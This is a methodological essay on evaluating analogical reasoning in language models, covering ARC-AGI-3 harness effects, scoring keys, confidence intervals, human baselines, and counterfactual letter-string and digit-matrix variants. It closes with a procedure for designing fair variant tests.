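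Chollet was fairly relaxed about the July result. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but finds it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now allows both conditions under its testing policy and labels each result.

The Provider Adapter gives better evidence of whether a model can infer unfamiliar rules. Under the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move, an extra difficulty that none of the human players faced. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, as long as readers understand that the ranking partly reflects how well the models take notes. It is also more useful for studying how a model chooses its moves, because the notes are visible. ARC Prize could see Astra inventing a compact shorthand for objects, positions and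 planned moves, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter keeps is hidden from the tester.

Neither harness let the model run code. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that did, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize advises against comparing those results directly with those of people, who had no such tools.

Adding features to a harness does not guarantee a high score. On the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one harness with memory and code tools at 5.2 per cent and another at 95.3 per cent. ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as it could into the second. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends varying both models and harnesses, because a test with one fixed harness can't separate their effects.

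Comparing scores from different conditions has already misled readers. Several outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake and gives the correct comparison, 62.7 per cent against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

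The Decoder similarly reported that Sol's 38.3 per cent beat the 30.2 per cent in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The games differed as well as the harness, because OpenAI used the public games and official scores come from hidden ones. It is unclear which games are harder, since ARC Prize describes the public ones as easier in its paper but as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 per cent. Anyone comparing such scores should first check that they come from the same harness and games.

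### Marking the answers

A grid or a game has a definite right answer, but a letter puzzle often doesn't. Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide which answers showed abstract reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell kept the same key so that their results would be comparable. An invented example shows how much the key can matter. Suppose 100 people and 100 runs of a model answer Hofstadter's puzzle about abc, abd and ijk:

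| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ijl | 85 | 70 |
| ijd | 12 | 28 |
| Anything else | 3 | 2 |

If only ijl counts as correct, people score 85 and the model scores 70. If the tester accepts every answer that follows from a rule fitting the example, people score 97 and the model scores 98. The first scoring key measures whether the model prefers the answer most people prefer, and the second measures whether it can apply some consistent rule.

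A third method doesn't require choosing a right answer. The tester takes the smaller of the two numbers in each row and adds them up, which gives 70 + 12 + 2 = 84, an overlap of 84 per cent between the model's answers and people's. The tester can then compare this with the overlap between two groups of people. The tester should choose the scoring method before seeing the model's answers, because an unexpected answer looks easier to defend when rejecting it would be inconvenient. Publishing the raw answers lets other people score them with their own answer key.

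The tester also has to decide what score counts as chance. In the story test, the solver could choose story A, story B or "both are equally analogous". Random choice among three options gives 33 per cent, but Lewis and Mitchell use 50. The higher figure is safer, because a solver may well rule out the third option, which is never right, and guess between the other two. A solver that always chooses story A also scores 50 per cent if the right story comes first half of the time, but would score 100 per cent if the tester always put the right story first.

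When answers are open-ended, the chance of guessing right is often close to zero but rarely easy to calculate. A tester can measure it by running a program that acts at random. ARC Prize did this for its games and set a limit of one random success in 10,000 tries per level. It allows a higher rate on opening levels, which serve as tutorials, and the chance of passing one of these at random is 1 in 355.

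### Sixteen of 18 against 11 of 18

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 each of their 18 story problems twice, swapping the order of the two candidate stories the second time. Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the detailed data that GPT-4 got 16 of the 18 problems right when the correct story came first but only 11 when it came second, a gap of 28 percentage points.

A 95 per cent interval shows how uncertain each figure is. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would include the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time. The "true accuracy" here is the model's accuracy on an endless supply of similar stories. The simplest textbook formula fails with so few items: for 16 of 18 it gives a range of 74 to 103 per cent. The Wilson interval stays within bounds:

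(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of stories and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent. With *p* = 16/18 = 0.889 and *n* = 18:

1. z²/2n = 0.107 and z²/n = 0.213.
2. Under the root, p(1 − p)/n = 0.0055 and z²/4n² = 0.0030. The root of their sum is 0.092, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.180.
3. The limits are (0.889 + 0.107 − 0.180) / 1.213 = 0.67 and (0.889 + 0.107 + 0.180) / 1.213 = 0.97.

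The same steps for 11 of 18 give a range of 39 to 80 per cent. So GPT-4 clearly did better than the 50 per cent expected by chance when the right story came first, but we can't tell whether it did better than guessing when the right story came second.

The overlap between the two intervals does not show that order made no difference. Overlapping intervals are a poor test of a difference, and these treat the two sets of answers as if they came from different stories, when the same 18 stories appear in both. A paired test is better because it uses only the stories that GPT-4 got right in one order and wrong in the other. Stories it got right in both orders, or wrong in both, give no information about the effect of order.

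Let *b* be the number of stories it got right only when the right answer came first, and *c* the number it got right only when the answer came second. The totals fix the difference, b − c = 16 − 11 = 5, but not the numbers themselves. Since GPT-4 missed only two stories when the answer came first, *c* is at most 2. That leaves three possibilities. If order has no effect, each of these stories is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, so we can calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur by chance:

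| b | c | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 × 1/32 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 × 8/128 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 × 46/512 | 0.18 |

The factor of 2 allows for a split in the other direction. None of the three would count as a reliable effect by the usual standard, which requires a probability below 0.05. Only the results for each story can show which row is correct, which is one reason to publish them.

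Lewis and Mitchell then ran the stories themselves. GPT-4 got 18 of 18 right when the answer came first and 13 of 18 when it came second. It missed none when the answer came first, so *c* is 0 and the probability is 0.06. The repeat makes an order effect more believable, but it would be wrong to combine the two runs as if they covered 36 different stories, because similar models tend to get the same stories wrong.

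People showed no such effect. They were right in 292 of 373 cases when the correct answer came first and in 272 of 347 when it came second, 78 per cent each time. If we treat every answer as independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 6 percentage points either way. But the 720 answers cover only 18 stories, so adding participants can't show whether the result would hold for other stories.

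Eighteen stories are enough to show that a model is far above chance, or to find an effect so strong that six or more stories change in one direction and none in the other. That is too few to rank two solvers whose accuracy differs by ten points. Measuring an accuracy of about 80 per cent to within 5 points either way takes roughly 250 stories.

Testers can also count a story as solved only if the model chooses correctly with the answer options in both orders. In the repeat run, this lowers GPT-4's accuracy from 86 per cent to 72. Under this rule, a solver that always picks the first option scores zero, and one that guesses between the two scores 25 per cent on average.

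### Who the people were

A claim that a model matches people depends on which people took the test and how hard they tried. For the story problems, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 245 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants had to speak English as their first language, live in one of six countries and have had all their earlier work on the site approved. Each person was paid $6, plus $1 for each of the six problems they answered correctly.

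Two of the questions were attention checks, which are easy for anyone who reads them and catch people who click at random. Lewis and Mitchell warned people that they would not be paid if they failed the checks, and rejected five of the 245 participants.

Without such precautions, a weak human sample can make a model look strong. Suppose that people who try get 90 per cent of the stories right, but 30 per cent of the sample click at random and get half right. The human average is then

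0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 per cent

A model that scores 86 per cent would seem to beat people, even though it does worse than everyone who was paying attention. These numbers are invented, and Lewis and Mitchell's checks make it unlikely that so many of their participants were guessing. But their participants did better than those of Webb and colleagues on digit matrices and the simplest letter puzzles, so part of a model's lead over people may disappear with a different sample.

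In the letter and matrix studies, people first solved a simple practice example and then saw its solution, while the models received no example with the prompts that Lewis and Mitchell finally used. This gave people an advantage, though probably a small one on letter puzzles, since a solved example helped the models little. A tester can avoid this difference by giving people and models the same practice item.

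ARC Prize did more to keep conditions equal for people and models. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions with members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and the same brief prompt as the models, and nobody told them that the study was related to AI.

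The bonus unintentionally led some participants to rush through the games looking for easy ones, and ARC Prize left their sessions out of its analysis. It also counted a game as attempted only if the player made more than 30 moves. Both decisions are reasonable, but they remove people who gave up quickly, which makes human performance look better. Reporting the results with and without these exclusions would show the size of this effect.

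### Average people or the best ones

ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people finished each game. For the 25 public games, its figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and two of the games had only two successful players each. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent by the official formula.

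GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent on those games therefore looks poor compared with 100 per cent but respectable compared with 48 per cent. The 48 per cent figure is the fairer comparison for a single model, because no one person solved every game. The 100 per cent figure is useful for showing that the games aren't impossible or broken.

The official formula uses yet another group, the people who finished the level in question. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player among those who finished, partly because one lucky early move could decide who came second. This is still a demanding standard on a hard level, because if only three of ten people finish, the median finisher is the second-best of the ten. Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That is strong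 evidence that it learns these games from less experience than most people. It was more expensive, though, at about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

The older grid puzzles show the same spread. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from more than 1,700 people on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. On average, people solved 76.2 per cent of the training tasks and 64.2 per cent of the harder evaluation tasks, with up to three attempts at each. In the same study, 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. The two people who tried the private tasks solved nearly all of them. A model that scored 80 per cent would be above the average person but well below those two, so whether it had reached "human level" would depend on which people it was compared with.

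*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to state the number of human participants and any important differences between their test and the model's. A report that summarises human scores with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model must also give a reason. Researchers testing analogy could adopt these rules unchanged and add the full spread of human scores, so that readers can see where the model falls within it.

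## Testing with unfamiliar versions of the same problems

A variant test restates a problem in unfamiliar material but keeps its relations the same. A solver that maps relations should do about as well on the new version, while one that recalls answers or relies on a rule for familiar material should do worse. Researchers used such tests to challenge the claim that GPT-3 reasons by analogy. Both sides accept that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on several of the variants, but they disagree about why.

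### What a drop in accuracy can mean

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the name "counterfactual tasks" for variant tests of language models. One example is arithmetic in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and a 1 in the second place stands for nine. In base nine, 15 + 16 is 32 instead of 31, although the method of adding columns and carrying is the same. A model that answers 31 may be able to add only in base ten, or it may have ignored the instruction about the base. A comprehension check, such as asking which number follows 18 in base nine (20), helps to separate these cases.

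A model can pass such a check and still find the variant harder for reasons that have nothing to do with analogy. Suppose a solver finds the right relation with probability *m* and does everything else correctly with probability *s*. "Everything else" includes looking up letters, keeping its place and writing out the answer. If the two are independent, then

accuracy = m × s

A model might score 81 per cent on the original puzzles, with *m* and *s* both at 0.9, and 45 per cent on the variants. The drop could mean that *m* fell to 0.5, so the model often missed the relation in the new material, or that *s* fell to 0.5 while *m* stayed at 0.9. A drop in accuracy is evidence about relational mapping only if *s* stayed the same, which testers often assume without saying so.

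Researchers usually check whether the unfamiliar version of a problem is harder by giving people both versions. If people are just as accurate on the unfamiliar one, it is no harder for them. It may still be harder for a language model, which was trained on many examples of the ordinary alphabet and can't follow a printed list with a finger.

### GPT-3 against students

The letter puzzles in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* use six transformations:

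| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Successor | abcd → abce |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde |
| Repair the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

In the simplest puzzles, the target is another run of letters, such as ijkl. Webb, Holyoak and Lu made harder ones by altering the target in up to three further ways, for example by reversing it, doubling each letter or using numbers in place of letters.

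They also invented digit matrices, which are Raven's matrices written as text. In the matrix below, each row has the same three digits in a different order, so the missing digit is 5.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | ? |

Other matrices combine several rules or follow a logical one. A logical rule might be that the third panel of each row contains every digit from the first two.

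GPT-3 did better than the average student on both letter puzzles and digit matrices. On letter puzzles, its odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times the students'. On digit matrices, its odds were 1.88 times the students' when solvers wrote the answer and 6.27 times when they chose from a list. If students were right half of the time, GPT-3 would be right 64, 65 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively. Students' scores varied a great deal, and the best of the 40 who took the matrix test got everything right.

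De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download, and confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the digit-matrix effects. The result therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of GPT-3.

GPT-3 also tended to struggle with the same types of letter puzzle as the students, with a correlation of 0.70 between their accuracies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu took such patterns as a sign of human-like processing. Hodel and West (2023) suggest in *Response* that difficult puzzles may also have fewer worked solutions in the training text. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

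Hodel and West also objected to the description of the test as "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task. During peer review, Webb, Holyoak and Lu had acknowledged that GPT-3 might have seen other letter-string puzzles, because some web pages discuss them. But nobody had published any digit matrices before the study, so GPT-3 couldn't have solved those by recalling the items, although it could still have learned from similar number patterns.

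### Shuffling the alphabet

Hodel and West put the alphabet in a random order and printed it above each puzzle:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose that bfzt changes to bfzn. What does pdic change to?

1. In this alphabet b, f, z and t stand next to each other in that order, so bfzt is a run, like abcd in the ordinary alphabet.
2. The first three letters stay the same and t becomes n, which is the letter right after t.
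3. The string pdic is also a run, and its last letter, c, plays the role of t.
4. The letter after c is s, so the answer is pdis.

Some wrong answers show what mistake the solver made. A solver who answers pdid has found the right transformation but applied it in the ordinary alphabet, where d follows c. One who answers pdin has copied the n from the example, the same literal reading that gave ijd in Hofstadter's puzzle.

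Hodel and West also made the steps larger, so that a letter might change to the one two places after it. They gave 50 puzzles of each type to GPT-3 and also tested 121 undergraduates. With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six transformations, while the students did about as well as on the original puzzles. The two exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting. In both, all the letters of the answer are already in the target, so the solver never has to find a new one in the alphabet.

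Before running the human experiment, Hodel and West showed GPT-3's failures to Webb, who expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too. People did not find them much harder, and this failed prediction is good evidence that the variant is no harder for people.

Their comprehension check was much weaker. They gave GPT-3 puzzles with the shuffled alphabet but ordinary steps, and counted it as able to process the alphabet if it kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy. GPT-3 passed on every transformation except predecessor. But a model that loses up to 70 per cent of its accuracy on the easier version may well be having trouble with the alphabet itself.

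### More alphabets and better checks

Lewis and Mitchell made increasingly unfamiliar alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets at each level. They also made alphabets out of symbols. Their 263 participants each solved 14 puzzles. The table shows average percentage accuracy across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Further alterations to the target | None | One | Two | Three |
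|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

The 30-point gap between people and GPT-4 in the first column is the most often quoted result, but it averages over all the alphabets, so it doesn't by itself show a drop. The evidence for a drop comes from comparing the alphabets. People's scores stayed roughly level across them, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols.

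People's accuracy also fell substantially with an alphabet of symbols once the target had one further alteration. With three alterations, people and models did badly whatever the alphabet, so we can learn little about either from those puzzles. GPT-3's 33.3 per cent on them also looks better than it should beside people's 35.8, because it leaves out the symbol puzzles, which Lewis and Mitchell ran after they had lost access to GPT-3.

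Their comprehension checks asked for the letter before or after a given one. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97 per cent of the time. GPT-3 named the next letter only 82 per cent of the time. The worked puzzle needs two such look-ups, from t to n and from c to s, so GPT-3's slips alone would bring a perfect solver down to about

0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67

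Trouble reading the alphabet could therefore explain part of GPT-3's drop. It explains much less of GPT-4's drop, unless looking up letters is harder in the middle of a puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of wrong answers to the simple puzzles. About 39 per cent of people's errors followed a different rule that fitted the example, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. Counting those answers as correct would raise people's accuracy from 75 to about 85 per cent and GPT-4's from 45 to about 57. These estimates are rough because the samples included equal numbers of errors from each type of puzzle, but they suggest that strict scoring did not create the gap between people and GPT-4.

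Among the other errors, GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. We would expect this error from a system using a narrow rule that works only on familiar material. Lewis and Mitchell don't count it separately, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy it accounts for.

### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell made two variants of the digit matrices. One moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position, and the other replaced the digits with symbols.

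| Average accuracy, per cent | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher than people on the original matrices but much lower than people when the blank was moved. A comprehension check asked the models where the blank was in a very simple matrix. GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions of the blank and GPT-3.5 for six.

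A language model learns to predict what comes next, and a matrix with its last panel missing is a text to continue. When the blank is in the first row, the solver has to work out the rule from the rows below and apply it backwards. GPT-4 had probably learned a procedure that worked well for continuing such patterns but didn't extend to filling gaps. That procedure would be narrow, though tied to the problem's layout rather than its contents.

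Replacing every digit in the matrices with a symbol, however, made almost no difference to either model's performance. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the matrices in which digits go up or down, which means the averages are not quite comparable. When they compared the remaining types separately, the models did slightly worse with symbols only on the logic matrices. GPT-4 was therefore robust to one unfamiliar version of a task but not to another, and a tester who had tried only one of them would have reached the wrong general conclusion.

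### Did GPT-4 fail at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests precise counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet. Language models were known to do such counting badly. In terms of the formula above, they think *s* fell and *m* did not.

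Their main evidence is the experiment in which GPT-4 could write and run code. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 per cent of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. With code it did about as well as people, but when the researchers told the same system not to use code, it solved only 22.5 per cent. The improvement therefore came from running the code. GPT-4 also did better when it could write out its reasoning in words, but still worse than people.

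Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. For distances from −2 to 2, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking one of those values at random.

An earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), gives the results with code for 120 puzzles, half of them with single steps and half with double steps. The counts of errors in it imply these scores:

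| Transformation | Right answers out of 20 | Errors that followed another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Successor | 19 | 0 of 1 |
| Predecessor | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 of 2 |
| Repair the sequence | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Sort | 6 | 6 of 14 |
| All | 70 of 120 | 23 of 50 |

GPT-4 with code was right on 58 per cent of the 120 puzzles, give or take about 9 points. "Matched people" therefore means that the study found no clear difference, though it could have missed a moderate one.

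The code helped mainly with puzzles whose answers depend on a letter's position. GPT-4 never gave the expected answer when it had to repair a sequence, but most of its answers were defensible. Sorting puzzles show how an unexpected answer can be defensible. If xklyw changes to xylkw, the solver may think that the letters have been put in the order of the puzzle's alphabet, or that the second and fourth letters have been swapped. For the target hrqaj, the first rule gives jrqah and the second gives haqrj.

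All nine failures at extending a sequence involved double steps. In each, GPT-4 assumed a single step instead of running code to measure it, as it did in the one such puzzle it solved. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting, but a solver that defaults to the most common rule without checking the example would make the same mistake.

GPT-4's training text might also have included Hodel and West's puzzles, which were online by then. Webb and colleagues addressed this worry well with two tests. They gave GPT-4 puzzles with a newly shuffled alphabet, and it did just as well as before when it could run code. They also tested an older version of GPT-4, trained before the puzzles appeared, and found that it did as badly without code as the newer version.

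### Is looking up a letter part of the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that solving the puzzles requires knowing each letter's numerical position. In the worked example, a solver only needs to see that n comes right after t, and s right after c, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They add that they wanted to test understanding of "next" in an unfamiliar order, so it isn't a side issue.

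Counting is unnecessary, at least for single steps, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 failed to map the relation. A solver could be good at recognising that c plays the role of t but bad at finding a letter's neighbour in a list, which is a different operation.

The two comprehension checks seem to conflict because they measured different things. GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbour when Lewis and Mitchell asked for it, but could not give the distance between two letters when Webb and colleagues asked for that. Solving a puzzle takes some of both skills, because the solver must first notice how n is related to t and then produce the letter that is related to c in the same way. Neither team asked GPT-4 whether n comes right after t, which is the most relevant question for the first step.

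Psychologists who study children have long had the same problem. A child may fail a test even when it has the ability being tested, because it doesn't understand the question or can't hold back a tempting answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply this idea to language models and call these extra difficulties "auxiliary task demands". In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the sum in a story adds an auxiliary demand.

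Hu and Frank tested 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the digit matrices in two ways. In one condition a model had to write the answer, and in the other the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the listed answers. Models did better with the list, and the difference was larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank conclude that demanding tests hide abilities that small models have.

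For the digit matrices, guessing could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can solve a share *q* of the puzzles, and picks at random among *k* listed answers for the rest. Its odds of being right with the list are then

1 + 1 / ((k − 1)·q)

times its odds when it has to write the answer. With eight options, a model that can solve 5 per cent of the puzzles would have almost four times the odds with the list, and one that can solve 80 per cent would have only about 1.2 times. The gap shrinks as models improve, even though no ability was hidden. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they measured how well models predicted the last word of a passage, where guessing from a list plays no part. So their general point has independent support, but the matrix result is weak evidence for it.

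Their work gives testers a good reason to look for auxiliary demands, especially in small models. It can't show that such a demand caused GPT-4's failure on shuffled alphabets, because they didn't test that model or use those puzzles. Similarly, Hodel and West point out that adults would probably do better than children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude from this that children can't reason by analogy.

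The code experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply the transformation once it had the positions, but weaker evidence that it wasn't relying on a narrow rule. The code, which counts from zero, turns bfzt and bfzn into 5, 6, 7, 8 and 5, 6, 7, 9, a kind of pattern very common in training text. A model that could handle such patterns only in numbers would have done equally well. Webb and colleagues accept that GPT-4 turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and reply that people do this too when they reason by analogy. That is a fair description of people, but GPT-4's success would then depend partly on the conversion and partly on its familiarity with numbers.

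A cleaner experiment would give the model a tool that only names the letter before or after a given one. The model would no longer have to search the alphabet, but it wouldn't get numbers either. If its accuracy rose to the human level, Webb and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

Difficulty with counting probably explains part of GPT-4's drop on shuffled alphabets, particularly with double steps. It can't explain the drop on matrices with a moved blank, where the digits keep their usual order. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the alphabet failures point to problems with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation, but accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between these. The experiments do show that GPT-3 and GPT-4, answering at once and without tools, were less robust than people to unfamiliar versions of simple puzzles.

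### Children, Greek letters and symbols

Children should struggle with analogies in unfamiliar alphabets if such alphabets make analogies harder for everyone. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and several language models. Each attempted five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then ten with the same rules, five in Greek letters and five in an invented list of symbols. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

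| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored well above the children on the first alphabet but well below them on the last. The change in scores matters more here than the scores themselves, because a solver can be mediocre at these puzzles and still do about equally well on all three alphabets, as the children did. Practice with the same rules may have helped the children with the later alphabets, but the models could have benefited too, since each prompt included the earlier puzzles and the model's answers.

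Stevenson and colleagues also ran a comprehension check, asking for letters one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well on it in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 points. This is the study's best evidence that the drop had a cause other than trouble reading the list. Llama 3.1 had trouble with the symbol list even in the check, so its sharp drop on the symbol puzzles is weaker evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

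In a further check, the models attempted analogies that each used only one rule. Repeating a letter was easy for them in every alphabet, and it is the only rule that doesn't depend on the order of the letters. Moving backwards or by two places in the symbol list was hard for all the models.

Three details of the study make its figures less certain. The first is a 10-token limit on the models' replies, when people had no comparable limit. It ruled out intermediate steps and could have cut off a model that began by restating the question. The limit may have mattered most with the Greek alphabet, because the models received the letters as words such as "epsilon", which take more tokens.

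Another is the answer key, which counted literal answers as wrong. If ab changes to acc, for example, then gh could become gcc. Across all three alphabets, 13 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were of this kind, and none of the children's were. Accepting them would raise GPT-4o from 65 to 78 per cent overall and leave the children at 66. Whether it would reduce GPT-4o's drop depends on which alphabets those answers came from.

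The expected answers to three of the five symbol puzzles also don't fit the list printed in the paper, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. One puzzle requires the symbol after `{`, which should be `?`, but the key has `=`. The key fits a list without the question mark and with a closing bracket at the end. Adults scored 89 per cent, so they almost certainly saw a list that matched the key. Anyone who relies on the models' symbol scores should check in the published data that the models did too.

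### No reruns with reasoning models

All these results come from models released between 2022 and 2024, most of which had to answer immediately. No one appears to have published a rerun of the shuffled-alphabet or symbol puzzles with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. In May 2026, Donvito and Lieto still relied on Lewis and Mitchell's scores for GPT-3 to GPT-4 when they rated how well language models serve as models of human analogy. The closest results for reasoning models come from Camposampiero and colleagues, who used longer and noisier matrices.

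*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses Webb, Holyoak and Lu's letter puzzles with small models and the ordinary alphabet. Even in that alphabet, a Gemma model given two examples of replacing a letter with the one before it got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, although it always copied the last, unchanged letter correctly. A tester should therefore check each transformation in the ordinary alphabet before attributing a failure to an unfamiliar one.

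Current systems would probably solve most of the simple variants. They can write out as many steps as they need, and the best ones solve nearly all of the hidden grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which are considerably harder. This prediction would be easy to check by rerunning the test. Testing the same model with and without room to write out its steps would also help settle the old dispute.

### Building a fair variant

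The dispute suggests a procedure for anyone who wants to build a variant test.

1. Decide which rival explanation the variant should test, and change only what that explanation depends on. To test for a rule tied to the ordinary alphabet, change the alphabet and keep the size of the steps. If two changes are of interest, test each alone as well as both together.

2. Write the puzzles in pairs, with the same transformation in familiar and unfamiliar material. Keep the answers about equally long in tokens, and check that each answer follows from the alphabet exactly as the solver will see it.

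3. Use several unfamiliar alphabets and several degrees of change. A gradual decline suggests dependence on similar training material, while a sudden fall after the first change suggests a problem with the new instructions. A single shuffled alphabet can also contain accidental runs of ordinary letters.

4. List every operation the puzzle requires and check each one separately. For the worked puzzle, these are recognising that n follows t, finding the letter after c and writing out a four-letter string. Include backward and double steps if the puzzles do.

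5. Add a control in which the rule is stated. For example, ask the solver to replace the last letter of pdic with the next letter in the shuffled alphabet. This keeps the look-up and the writing but removes the need to find the rule, so it gives an estimate of *s*. Dividing accuracy on the analogy puzzles by accuracy on this control then gives a rough estimate of *m*.

6. Give people the same puzzles and controls, with the same alphabet in view. Their results show whether the variant is harder for people, and the control has to do that job for the model.

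7. Run each model with and without room to write out its steps. Set the limit on its reply high enough that no answer is cut off, and count any that are.

8. Record each kind of wrong answer separately, such as pdid and pdin in the worked puzzle.

An invented example shows how the control in step 5 can change the conclusion. Two models have the same scores on the analogy puzzles but different scores when the rule is stated:

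| Per cent correct | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy puzzles, both models | 90 | 45 |
| Rule stated, model A | 98 | 50 |
| Rule stated, model B | 98 | 96 |

For model A, the estimate of *m* is 90/98, or 0.92, in the ordinary alphabet and 45/50, or 0.90, in the shuffled one. Model A finds the rule almost as often as before but has trouble applying it. For model B, the estimate falls from 0.92 to 45/96, or 0.47. Model B can use the shuffled alphabet well when told the rule, but fails about half the time when it has to work out the rule from an example.

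## Checking the rule behind a correct answer

A model can answer an item correctly using a wrong rule that happens to work there but may fail on the next item. Models also sometimes find the right rule but make a mistake in applying it. Accuracy doesn't show which rule a model used, so some researchers also examine the rule.

### Two rules that give the same answer

Language models usually receive coloured grids as digits, one for each colour, with 0 for black. In the invented puzzle below, each input has two horizontal bars and the output keeps one of them. Slashes separate the rows.

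| | Input | "Keep the upper bar" | "Keep the bar with the larger digit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 333 / 000 / 111 | 333 / 000 / 000 | 333 / 000 / 000 |
| Demonstration 2 | 888 / 000 / 222 | 888 / 000 / 000 | 888 / 000 / 000 |
| Test item | 666 / 000 / 444 | 666 / 000 / 000 | 666 / 000 / 000 |
| Extra item | 222 / 000 / 777 | 222 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 777 |

Both rules fit the demonstrations and solve the test item. Someone looking at coloured bars is unlikely to think of the second rule, because green isn't larger than blue. A model that reads digits might use it, and a correct answer to the test item wouldn't show which rule the model used.

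The two rules give different answers on the extra item. To build such an item, a tester writes down the rival rule and finds the feature it depends on, here the digits. The tester then makes that feature and the one the intended rule depends on, here position, lead to different answers, changing nothing else. A wrong answer is also informative, since 000 / 000 / 777 suggests that the system used the rival rule.

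Random variation helps expose rival rules. If the designer picks colours at random, the upper bar has the larger digit half of the time. A rival rule based on digit size that fits the demonstrations therefore gives the right answer on one test item with probability 1/2, on all of three items with probability 1/8 and on all of ten with probability 1/1,024. But random variation exposes only rules that depend on something that varies. If the upper bar always touched the top edge, "Keep the bar in the first row" would give the right answer on every item.

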